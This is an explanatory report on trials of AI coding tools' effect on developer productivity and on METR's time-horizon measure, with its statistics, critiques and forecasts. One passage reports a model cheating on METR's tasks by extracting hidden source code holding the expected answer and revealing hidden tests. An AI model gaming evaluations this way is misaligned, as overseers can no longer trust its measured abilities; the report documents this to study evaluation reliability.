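Hardly anyone expected this result. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists forecast 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Their forecasts for individual issues correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), so they could judge time in general but misjudged the effect of the tool. This is a problem for much of the other evidence, because surveys of developers are the most common way to measure productivity, according to a review cited in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding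 Agents* (2026).

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were big and complicated, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and its output was unreliable. The slowdown was larger on the issues developers knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work and another 4% waiting for it. These explanations come from interviews and small parts of the data, so they are less certain than the slowdown itself.

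Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so a common objection was that they were beginners with it. But those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and speed did not clearly improve over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Another objection was that people in an experiment about AI might use it more than they normally would. Some developers said they had, but they slowed down about as much as the others. Some may also have accepted a slower method because it was less tiring, which would make AI worth having even if the work took longer.

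The trial's narrow setting is a more serious limitation, which Becker and colleagues stress themselves. Its sixteen participants were experts working on projects they knew very well, which is close to the worst case for an AI assistant. The trial does not rule out large gains for someone starting a new program or working on unfamiliar code.

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that were new in early 2025, when coding agents were much less capable than they are now. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant wrote that he could believe AI had slowed him down during the trial, but found this far harder to believe of models released only months later.

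### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the method had stopped working well by then. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect.

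Both estimates probably understate the gain from AI, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without it. Some refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

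Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. Across all ten, AI would save 30% of the time. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 10%. The measured saving is also too low if the developers who gain most from AI drop out.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of these tasks. If people abandon the hardest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and could not say how long the first task had taken. Others reported that the quality of their work differed with and without AI.

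METR concludes that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but regards its own data as only very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, puts the overall time saving at 6%, with values between 5% and 25% for different tasks and developers. To allow for savings that selection may have hidden, its author deliberately leans towards high values and guesses 20%. Even that figure is based on tasks and developers that stayed in the trial, so it can't show what the missing ones would have gained.

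A fixed task avoids the problem, since participants can't choose what to submit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, had everyone spend eight hours making the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, so nobody had to work without AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8, which is large for two models from the same year. But the pilot used only one task, with a clear numerical goal, which suits AI. It also compared one model with another, so it doesn't estimate the gain over working without AI.

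### Trials that found gains

Most other trials have found that AI speeds programmers up, though they measured different things.

| Trial | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, 2023 | One small program, the same for everyone | Finished 55.8% faster |
| Three company experiments, 4,867 developers | Ordinary work | 26% more tasks completed |
| METR, early 2025, 16 developers | Own issues in familiar projects | 19% more time per task |
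| METR, from August 2025, 10 returning developers | Own issues | 18% less time per task |
| METR, from August 2025, 47 new developers | Own issues | 4% less time per task |

In the Copilot trial reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a basic web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Becker and colleagues point out that this task is not typical of software work and that the model's training data probably included many such servers. Participants could also see the tests their program had to pass.

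The company experiments by Cui and colleagues, summarised in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), are more realistic and far larger. Less experienced developers gained the most, which fits METR's finding that experts gained little or nothing. If the tasks stayed the same size, completing 26% more of them in the same working week means spending about 21% less time on each. But developers with AI might split one pull request into three, which would raise the count without any more work getting done. METR fixed its list of tasks before random assignment to avoid this problem.

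Researchers have no agreed measure of productivity. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research and counted 187 productivity indicators, of which a typical study uses five. They conclude that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple figure that applies in every context.

Time saved may also differ from value gained. In a survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers about the two separately, defining value as what they, their team or their managers would find valuable. A developer might use AI to build a dashboard in an afternoon instead of a week. If the dashboard was never worth a week of anyone's time, the firm has gained much less than a week of work.

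### From faster coding to finished software

Even when AI tools save coding time, delays later in the process can keep the benefit from reaching customers. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million recorded events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

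Suppose, for example, that a team has 40 hours a week for coding and 30 for review, and each change takes five hours to code and two to review. The team can code eight changes a week and review 15, so it finishes eight. Agents then cut coding to two hours per change, but review now takes two and a half because the code is less familiar. The team can code 20 changes a week but review only 12, so output rises by half even though coding is 2.5 times as fast.

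Objections like those the maintainers raised in METR's merge study lengthen these reviews. Automatic scoring counts a patch as finished when it passes the tests, but in a firm the reviewer starts work at roughly that point.

METR (2026) gives a more general formula for what faster coding is worth to a researcher:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the overall speed-up, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, g is the speed-up in coding, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can replace other work. For someone who spent half their time coding and now codes three times as fast, U is 1.5 if code is useless without a fixed amount of other work (σ near 0). U is 2 if extra code can easily replace other work (σ = 2), for instance because a researcher can run many experiments instead of planning one carefully. METR did not know which value of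 σ is right for AI research, so it tried a range. A trial that times individual coding tasks can estimate g, but a forecast of output also needs β and σ.

Demand can also limit AI's economic impact. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a study by Demirer and colleagues that found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in their use. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code without a matching increase in new software releases.

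### Grader, tasks and people

METR's merge study compared test results with maintainers' decisions on the same patches, so the 24-point gap comes from how the patches were graded, not from easier tasks or a better model. The study covered first drafts by models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is a poor guide to the size of the gap for the models of late 2026. Some gap is still likely, because the tests don't check whether the code is readable.

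METR's two grading studies provide less clear evidence about the effect of harder tasks than they seem to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 SWE-bench issues (54%) and on 38% of the harder tasks, but with only 18 harder tasks, the difference could be due to chance. None of its 15 larger patches was mergeable, which suggests that bigger jobs leave more to fix, although the reviewers and their standards also differed.

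In the Copilot trial, programmers finished 55.8% faster with AI. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed programmers down, even though the models were much stronger. Better AI can't explain that change, so the difference more likely comes from the tasks. The Copilot group wrote a small program from scratch, while the METR group repaired large projects they already knew well. A forecaster applying either result to a firm first needs to know which kind of work its programmers do.

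Much of the 2025 slowdown must come from how people used the tool. Developers in the AI group were free to ignore AI whenever it would not help, so if they had judged this perfectly, they could hardly have done worse than the other group. They lost time because they used AI on issues where it took more time than it saved, and even afterwards they didn't realise it. Benchmarks that run an agent alone cannot detect this loss, and firms might reduce it through experience or training even if the models don't improve.

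METR's returning developers went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster, but this change cannot be divided up in this way. Between the two trials, the models improved, the developers gained practice, the pay fell, and participants began to hold back the tasks on which AI helps most.

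## METR's time horizon: how it is measured and what it means

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the system is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and it has become one of the best-known measures of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the *New York Times* has compared METR's chart of horizons over time to Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the power of computer chips. They add that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development.

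METR's time horizon is appealing because it is measured in hours of human work, a unit economists can use. By contrast, a score of 90% on an exam means little outside the exam, and the Epoch Capabilities Index has an arbitrary scale. Hours also have no upper limit, so one chart can show both the weak models of 2019 and the strong ones of 2026. A forum post, *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, describes METR's hope for an "omnibenchmark" that could compare roughly any model on roughly any task. METR now warns against reading the results so broadly, because nearly all of its tasks involve software.

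### From timed tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four file names belongs to a shell script (a small program of typed commands). Fixing a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30, takes eight hours. Each task comes with complete instructions and automatic scoring.

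To find out how long the tasks take people, METR paid skilled professionals to do them as fast as they could, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

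Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, inside a scaffold that let it run commands and see the results. Kwa and colleagues counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, success meant reaching a threshold based on human performance. They gave less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that many versions of one puzzle would not dominate the result.

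Models succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates, which is why METR can use time as a measure of difficulty. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that amounts to

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The left side, the log-odds, is zero when success and failure are equally likely. A more capable model has a higher a. The slope b is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Setting p to 50% gives the horizon:

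h = 2^(a/b)

A model with a = 4.14 and b = 0.6, where t is in minutes, has a horizon of 2^6.9 minutes, or about two hours. These values are illustrative, though the slope is realistic. The table gives the chance of success at other task lengths for this model and for a successor with the same slope and twice the horizon.

| Time the task takes a person | Success with a 2-hour horizon | Success with a 4-hour horizon |
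|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 86% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 35% |
| 32 hours | 8% | 14% |

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. At 80%, the log-odds are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, so

80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386/b)

With b = 0.6, the multiplier is about a fifth, so the model with a two-hour horizon reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of b between about 0.54 and 0.69.

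However, the 80% figure is not an independent measurement, as Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, explains in a January 2026 note for METR. The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit results on short and long tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks that it used to fail, the fitted curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not got worse at anything.

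This method cannot measure time horizons at much higher success rates. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed on only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### A measure of difficulty

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs for a task, not to how long an AI can work alone, as many readers assume. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the measurements, explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They take fewer actions, look up less and often write a program in one go. A model with a two-hour horizon might therefore finish a task that takes a person two hours in twenty minutes.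 An agent could also run for a whole day and achieve nothing, and that would not raise its horizon.

The horizon also does not measure how much work an AI can do. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. On such tasks, an agent also has more chances to make an error it cannot recover from.

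Part of the growth in horizons came from better handling of errors. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts by two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the later o1. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, while o1 did this in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison makes GPT-4 look better than it should, because o1 solved many of the easier tasks and its failures came from harder ones.

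### Why half the time is not enough

Suppose a firm gives two-hour programming tasks to an AI with a two-hour horizon. If nobody checks the results, half of them will be wrong. In METR's tests a program scores results immediately, but in a firm, as with GDPval's documents, the time saved depends on how long a person takes to check them. If checking takes ten minutes and an engineer redoes the failures, the expected human time per task is 10 + 0.5 × 120, or 70 minutes. If checking takes an hour, the expected time is 120 minutes, so the firm saves no time by using the AI.

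Kwa points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly and hard to detect. On the illustrative curve, a model with a two-hour horizon reaches 98% only on tasks of about 80 seconds. METR's data cannot confirm a figure for such a high success rate, but the estimate gives an idea of how much shorter the horizon for unsupervised work could be.

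Running an AI again on the same task helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. If attempts were independent, two of them would produce at least one success on 75% of tasks, but a model tends to succeed every time or fail every time on a given task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, a second attempt would raise the share of tasks with at least one success only from 50% to 58%. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

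This consistency is also useful to employers. A firm that learns which of its two-hour tasks an AI can do could delegate those with much more confidence than a 50% success rate would justify. But it has to try the AI on its tasks to find out, because the time horizon doesn't show which ones the AI can do.

A longer horizon does not increase automation in proportion either. In the table, doubling the horizon raises the success rate on two-hour tasks from 50% to 65%. That cuts failures by 30%, but Kwa expects the remaining failures to be more complicated and to take more human labour each. He argues that to turn a horizon into time saved, researchers would also have to measure how long people using an AI on tasks of a given length spend writing instructions, waiting, and checking and repairing its work. That requires screen recordings or detailed logs, like those from METR's trials of developers.

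### Newcomers and tidy tasks

METR's human times come from people who had never seen the project before. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors and says they probably take longer than an expert would in a familiar job. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix a small set of issues from METR's own software and found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

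A repair that takes an experienced employee half an hour could therefore count as a task of two and a half to nine hours on METR's scale. A forecaster who compares a five-hour horizon with the time employees take to do their own tasks will overestimate what the AI can take over, since employees finish those tasks quickly partly because they know the job.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions, a definite end and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on the tidiest tasks, but weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because even METR's messy tasks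 were scored automatically.

None of METR's tasks involved repeated exchanges with another person, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. Kwa gives this as one reason why very long horizons are hard to interpret. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets normal feedback from a manager, or it might be able to finish a three-year project with no help, and we can't tell which from METR's tasks.

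Automatic scoring also lets AI companies train models on the sort of task METR can measure. The companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, so any task that a program can score can also serve as training material. Models therefore get the most practice on tasks of this sort. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original task set, argues that the longer tasks were mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which OpenAI had openly said it was training its coding models to do. Even if no company is cheating, horizons will rise faster on METR's tasks than on work that is hard to score if training effort goes where scoring is easy. Kwa accepts the general point and says that METR could avoid the problem only by building tasks more realistic than those in the companies' own training sets, which is hard.

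### Other kinds of work

When METR applied the same method to other fields, it found similar exponential growth, but the horizons varied widely. In mathematics they were close to those for software. For visual computer use, in which the AI looks at a screen and operates a mouse, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models saw the screen poorly. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon for software would have one of three to seven and a half minutes for visual computer use. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

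These differences help explain why people still do so many ten-minute office tasks when AI can manage programming tasks that take people hours. Booking a colleague's train may take ten minutes, but it involves an awkward website and some knowledge of when the colleague likes to travel, and a wrong ticket is expensive. The software horizon doesn't measure how well AI handles any of these difficulties.

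The time horizon hardly makes sense in some fields, because the method requires the time a task takes humans to predict whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak link between the two when it tested models on understanding videos. Mertens and colleagues found that AI success declined gently as text-based work tasks got longer, which Nguyen and Fithian also interpret as a weak link. Kwa would have expected the prices of SWE-Lancer's freelance jobs to reflect the hours of work, and says he still doesn't know why the prices failed to predict AI's success.

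If b in the formula were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about one 15,000th of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of a full working year (about 2,000 hours) would then succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes or less. Small changes in its success rates would also move the horizon by days or months. For work with such a low b, it is better to report the success rate directly, as Mertens and colleagues did.

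### A flat stretch between two and thirty minutes

Even within software, equal multiples of the horizon may not stand for equal gains in ability. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line in log₂(t) with a flexible function f:

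log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

The function f can curve, but it never decreases as tasks get longer. It is the same for all 26 AIs, so it describes how human time converts into difficulty for AI in general. METR had earlier tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each AI, but this predicted no better than the simple version, probably because each AI alone provides too little data. In Nguyen and Fithian's preferred model, each task also has its own difficulty, which varies around f, and tasks from the same family tend to have similar difficulties.

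They found that f is nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. An AI that can do a three-minute task can usually do a 25-minute one about as well. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

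A made-up case shows how the flat stretch exaggerates progress. Suppose an AI solves 52% of two-minute tasks and 46% of 30-minute tasks, and its success rate falls by the same amount each time the task length doubles in between. Its success rate reaches 50% at about five minutes, which is its time horizon. If a new version does three percentage points better at every length, its horizon is about 19 minutes, almost four times as long. On the steeper curve in the table, the same three points would lengthen the horizon by only about 15%.

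To check whether the bend is real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted results on the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. Their curves predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those AIs fall outside METR's published 95% intervals.

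Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and for a forecaster their argument mainly affects how to interpret past growth. GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, sits in the flat stretch, and the models that followed it could move past that stretch with relatively modest gains in ability. The flat stretch does not explain the fast growth since 2025, because the leading models' horizons were already past 30 minutes by then. A long-run average that includes the flat stretch still mixes easy doublings with harder ones. The data also cannot rule out another flat or steep stretch among tasks longer than those in METR's set.

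Their analysis also takes several things for granted, including that METR's tasks represent real software work and that human time is well measured.

### Why the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons

Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years.

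The horizons themselves are much less certain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than 20. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half. But errors tend to shift every model's horizon in the same direction. If METR picked tasks that are easy for AI relative to their length, every model's horizon will be too long, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new model's will change very little.

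In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human task times affect the horizons. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, although it often rests on a few attempts or on an estimate. When ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty, the intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, since a person giving up after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. According to Kwa, METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

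None of these changes altered the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. If the true horizons of four successive models are 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours and every measurement is 2.3 times too high, METR will report 2.3, 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4 hours, each still double the one before.

This protection disappears if the error depends on task length. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, for example, they would finish faster than the people who timed the easy tasks, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are and growth in horizons would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. Kwa reports a similar worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated times could distort the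 apparent speed-up in 2025.

An experiment in the original paper suggests that errors in estimated task lengths can be large. Kwa and colleagues also computed horizons from SWE-bench Verified, using developers' estimates of how long each fix would take. The doubling time was around 70 days, about half the 143 days that METR's own tasks gave for models from 2024. They suspected that the developers had underestimated the easy fixes, which would widen the range of task lengths and make progress look faster. Contamination may also have contributed, since many of the benchmark's answers later turned out to have leaked. Either way, a doubling time is less trustworthy when it depends on estimated task lengths.

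### Running out of long tasks

As horizons grew, they became harder to measure with METR's task set, because estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires plenty of tasks near and beyond that length. The critique of the original set counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. METR (2026) responded in January with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

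The larger set could reliably measure the best models for only a few months. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) didn't take the estimate literally but still concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. That conclusion is fair even though the estimate is noisy, because the bottom of the interval was slightly above the previous best estimate. Cotra also described the benchmark as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

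Cheating made the measurements even less reliable. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) tested it and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. The model's measured time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

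| Model and treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

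METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible if the question is whether the model did the work. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low an estimate of its ability. Counting the same attempts as successes gives it credit for work it never did. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

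### The update of November 2026

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research, which its full title describes as "getting harder to measure". The new set has tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, and more open-ended work.

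Time horizons are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original rate of one doubling every seven months.

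The faster rate was already apparent in January, when Kwa noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, or one doubling every three and a half months. After Time Horizon 1.1 came out, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* also put growth at tenfold a year, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

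The week-long horizon is probably the least certain METR has published, because the human times in the new task set are mostly estimates. Few people will spend a week on a test task, and a reliable average requires several people to do so. Suppose the true horizon rose from 4 hours to 20 over a year, but experts overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, so METR reported 40. Growth would appear tenfold instead of fivefold, and the doubling time would appear to be 3.6 months instead of 5.2. ErnestScribbler's check does not rule out this kind of error, which becomes more likely as estimates replace timings for the longest tasks.

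METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs for use in their own work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These descriptions are not fully consistent, but in both the best models are near the threshold and well short of a dependable colleague. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

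Reinforcement learning may explain the difference. In programming and mathematics, a program can check an answer within seconds, so training can reward correct ones. It may take a year to find out whether a research direction was well chosen, and experts may still disagree then. Models therefore get far less practice at such choices.

There are too few judgement tasks to show a trend. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish, so nobody yet knows whether models are improving at it as fast as at programming or several times more slowly. This matters a great deal to economic forecasts, because managers, lawyers and researchers spend much of their time on decisions that no program can score. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its own employees than on the easier-to-verify tasks in METR's original set.

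## Extending the time-horizon trend, and checking it against real work

METR's trend is easy to extend, which is one reason why forecasters like it. If the present horizon is h, the target is H and horizons double every d months, then

time to target = d × log₂(H / h)

The usual target is a horizon of 167 hours, a working month. METR's older task set could measure horizons reliably up to about 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings. This would take about 24 months at the original rate of one doubling every seven months, and about 12 months at the recent rate of one every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about 40 hours, a working week, so it has 2.1 doublings to go, which would take 14 months at the slower rate and 7 at the faster.

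The doubling time depends on which years and tasks the forecaster uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The older task set gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Changing the set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the new set and estimated the times for the rest.

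All these dates refer to METR's tests. Suppose that a model's horizon at work is always one fortieth of its horizon on the tests, because work is messier. A model with a 16-hour horizon on the tests would then manage 24 minutes at work. The horizon at work would double as often as the horizon on the tests, but it would need log₂(40), or 5.3, more doublings to reach the same length. A month-long horizon would therefore arrive at work 19 months later than on the tests at the faster rate, and 37 months later at the slower one.

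A widening gap would push the forecast back further. If horizons double every 3.6 months on the tests but only every seven months at work, the gap doubles about every seven months. Starting from 24 minutes, a month-long horizon at work would be 61 months away instead of 31. Test results alone cannot show which of these cases is real.

### METR's projection of 2025

Kwa and colleagues projected in March 2025 that AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month within five years, "if these results generalize to real-world software tasks" (quoted in *Interpreting the METR time horizons post*). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a time horizon of about an hour. A month of work was therefore 7.4 doublings away, and at seven months per doubling, the trend would reach it in mid-2029.

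On the tests, progress has been much faster than that.

| Model | Release | Horizon if doubling every 7 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour (starting point) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.8 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.3 hours | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6.6 hours | About 40 hours |

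The estimates for the first three models come from the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, and those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are higher than METR's original figures. The last estimate comes from the November 2026 task set, whose human completion times are largely estimated. Even if that estimate is double the true horizon, the true horizon would be about 20 hours, three times what the seven-month trend predicted.

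Some forecasters instead overestimated progress. ryan_greenblatt (2025) describes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was less than half that on both of METR's task sets. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, and concluded that progress had sped up somewhat but without very large jumps.

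### AI 2027 and faster-than-exponential growth

The best-known forecast to use time horizons is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI takes over the programming at an AI company, then the research, and soon far exceeds human ability. To estimate when the first step will happen, the forecasters decide how long a horizon an AI would need to replace the company's programmers, then extend METR's trend to that length. They also allow for AI speeding up AI research, which brings the later steps closer.

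By 2027 in the scenario, AI can complete tasks that take people years. Horizons in early 2025 were too short to reach that length in time with a constant doubling time of several months, so the forecast needs the doubling time to keep shrinking. A comment in the forum thread *METR measuring AI ability to complete long tasks* gives an argument for expecting this. A person needs many more skills for a one-hour task than for a six-minute one, but only a few more for a ten-day task than for a one-day task. If AI acquires skills at a steady rate, each tenfold increase in task length should therefore take less time than the last. The comment also notes that progress slows as computing power and data get harder to add, which works against this effect.

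The argument is plausible for very long tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian found the opposite among shorter ones. They found that the step from 30 minutes to five hours was harder than the step from three minutes to 30 minutes.

A small change in the assumed acceleration moves the forecast a long way. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

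d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Suppose the horizon is 40 hours in September 2026, the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and AI needs a horizon of ten working years (20,000 hours) to reach some milestone. That is nine doublings away.

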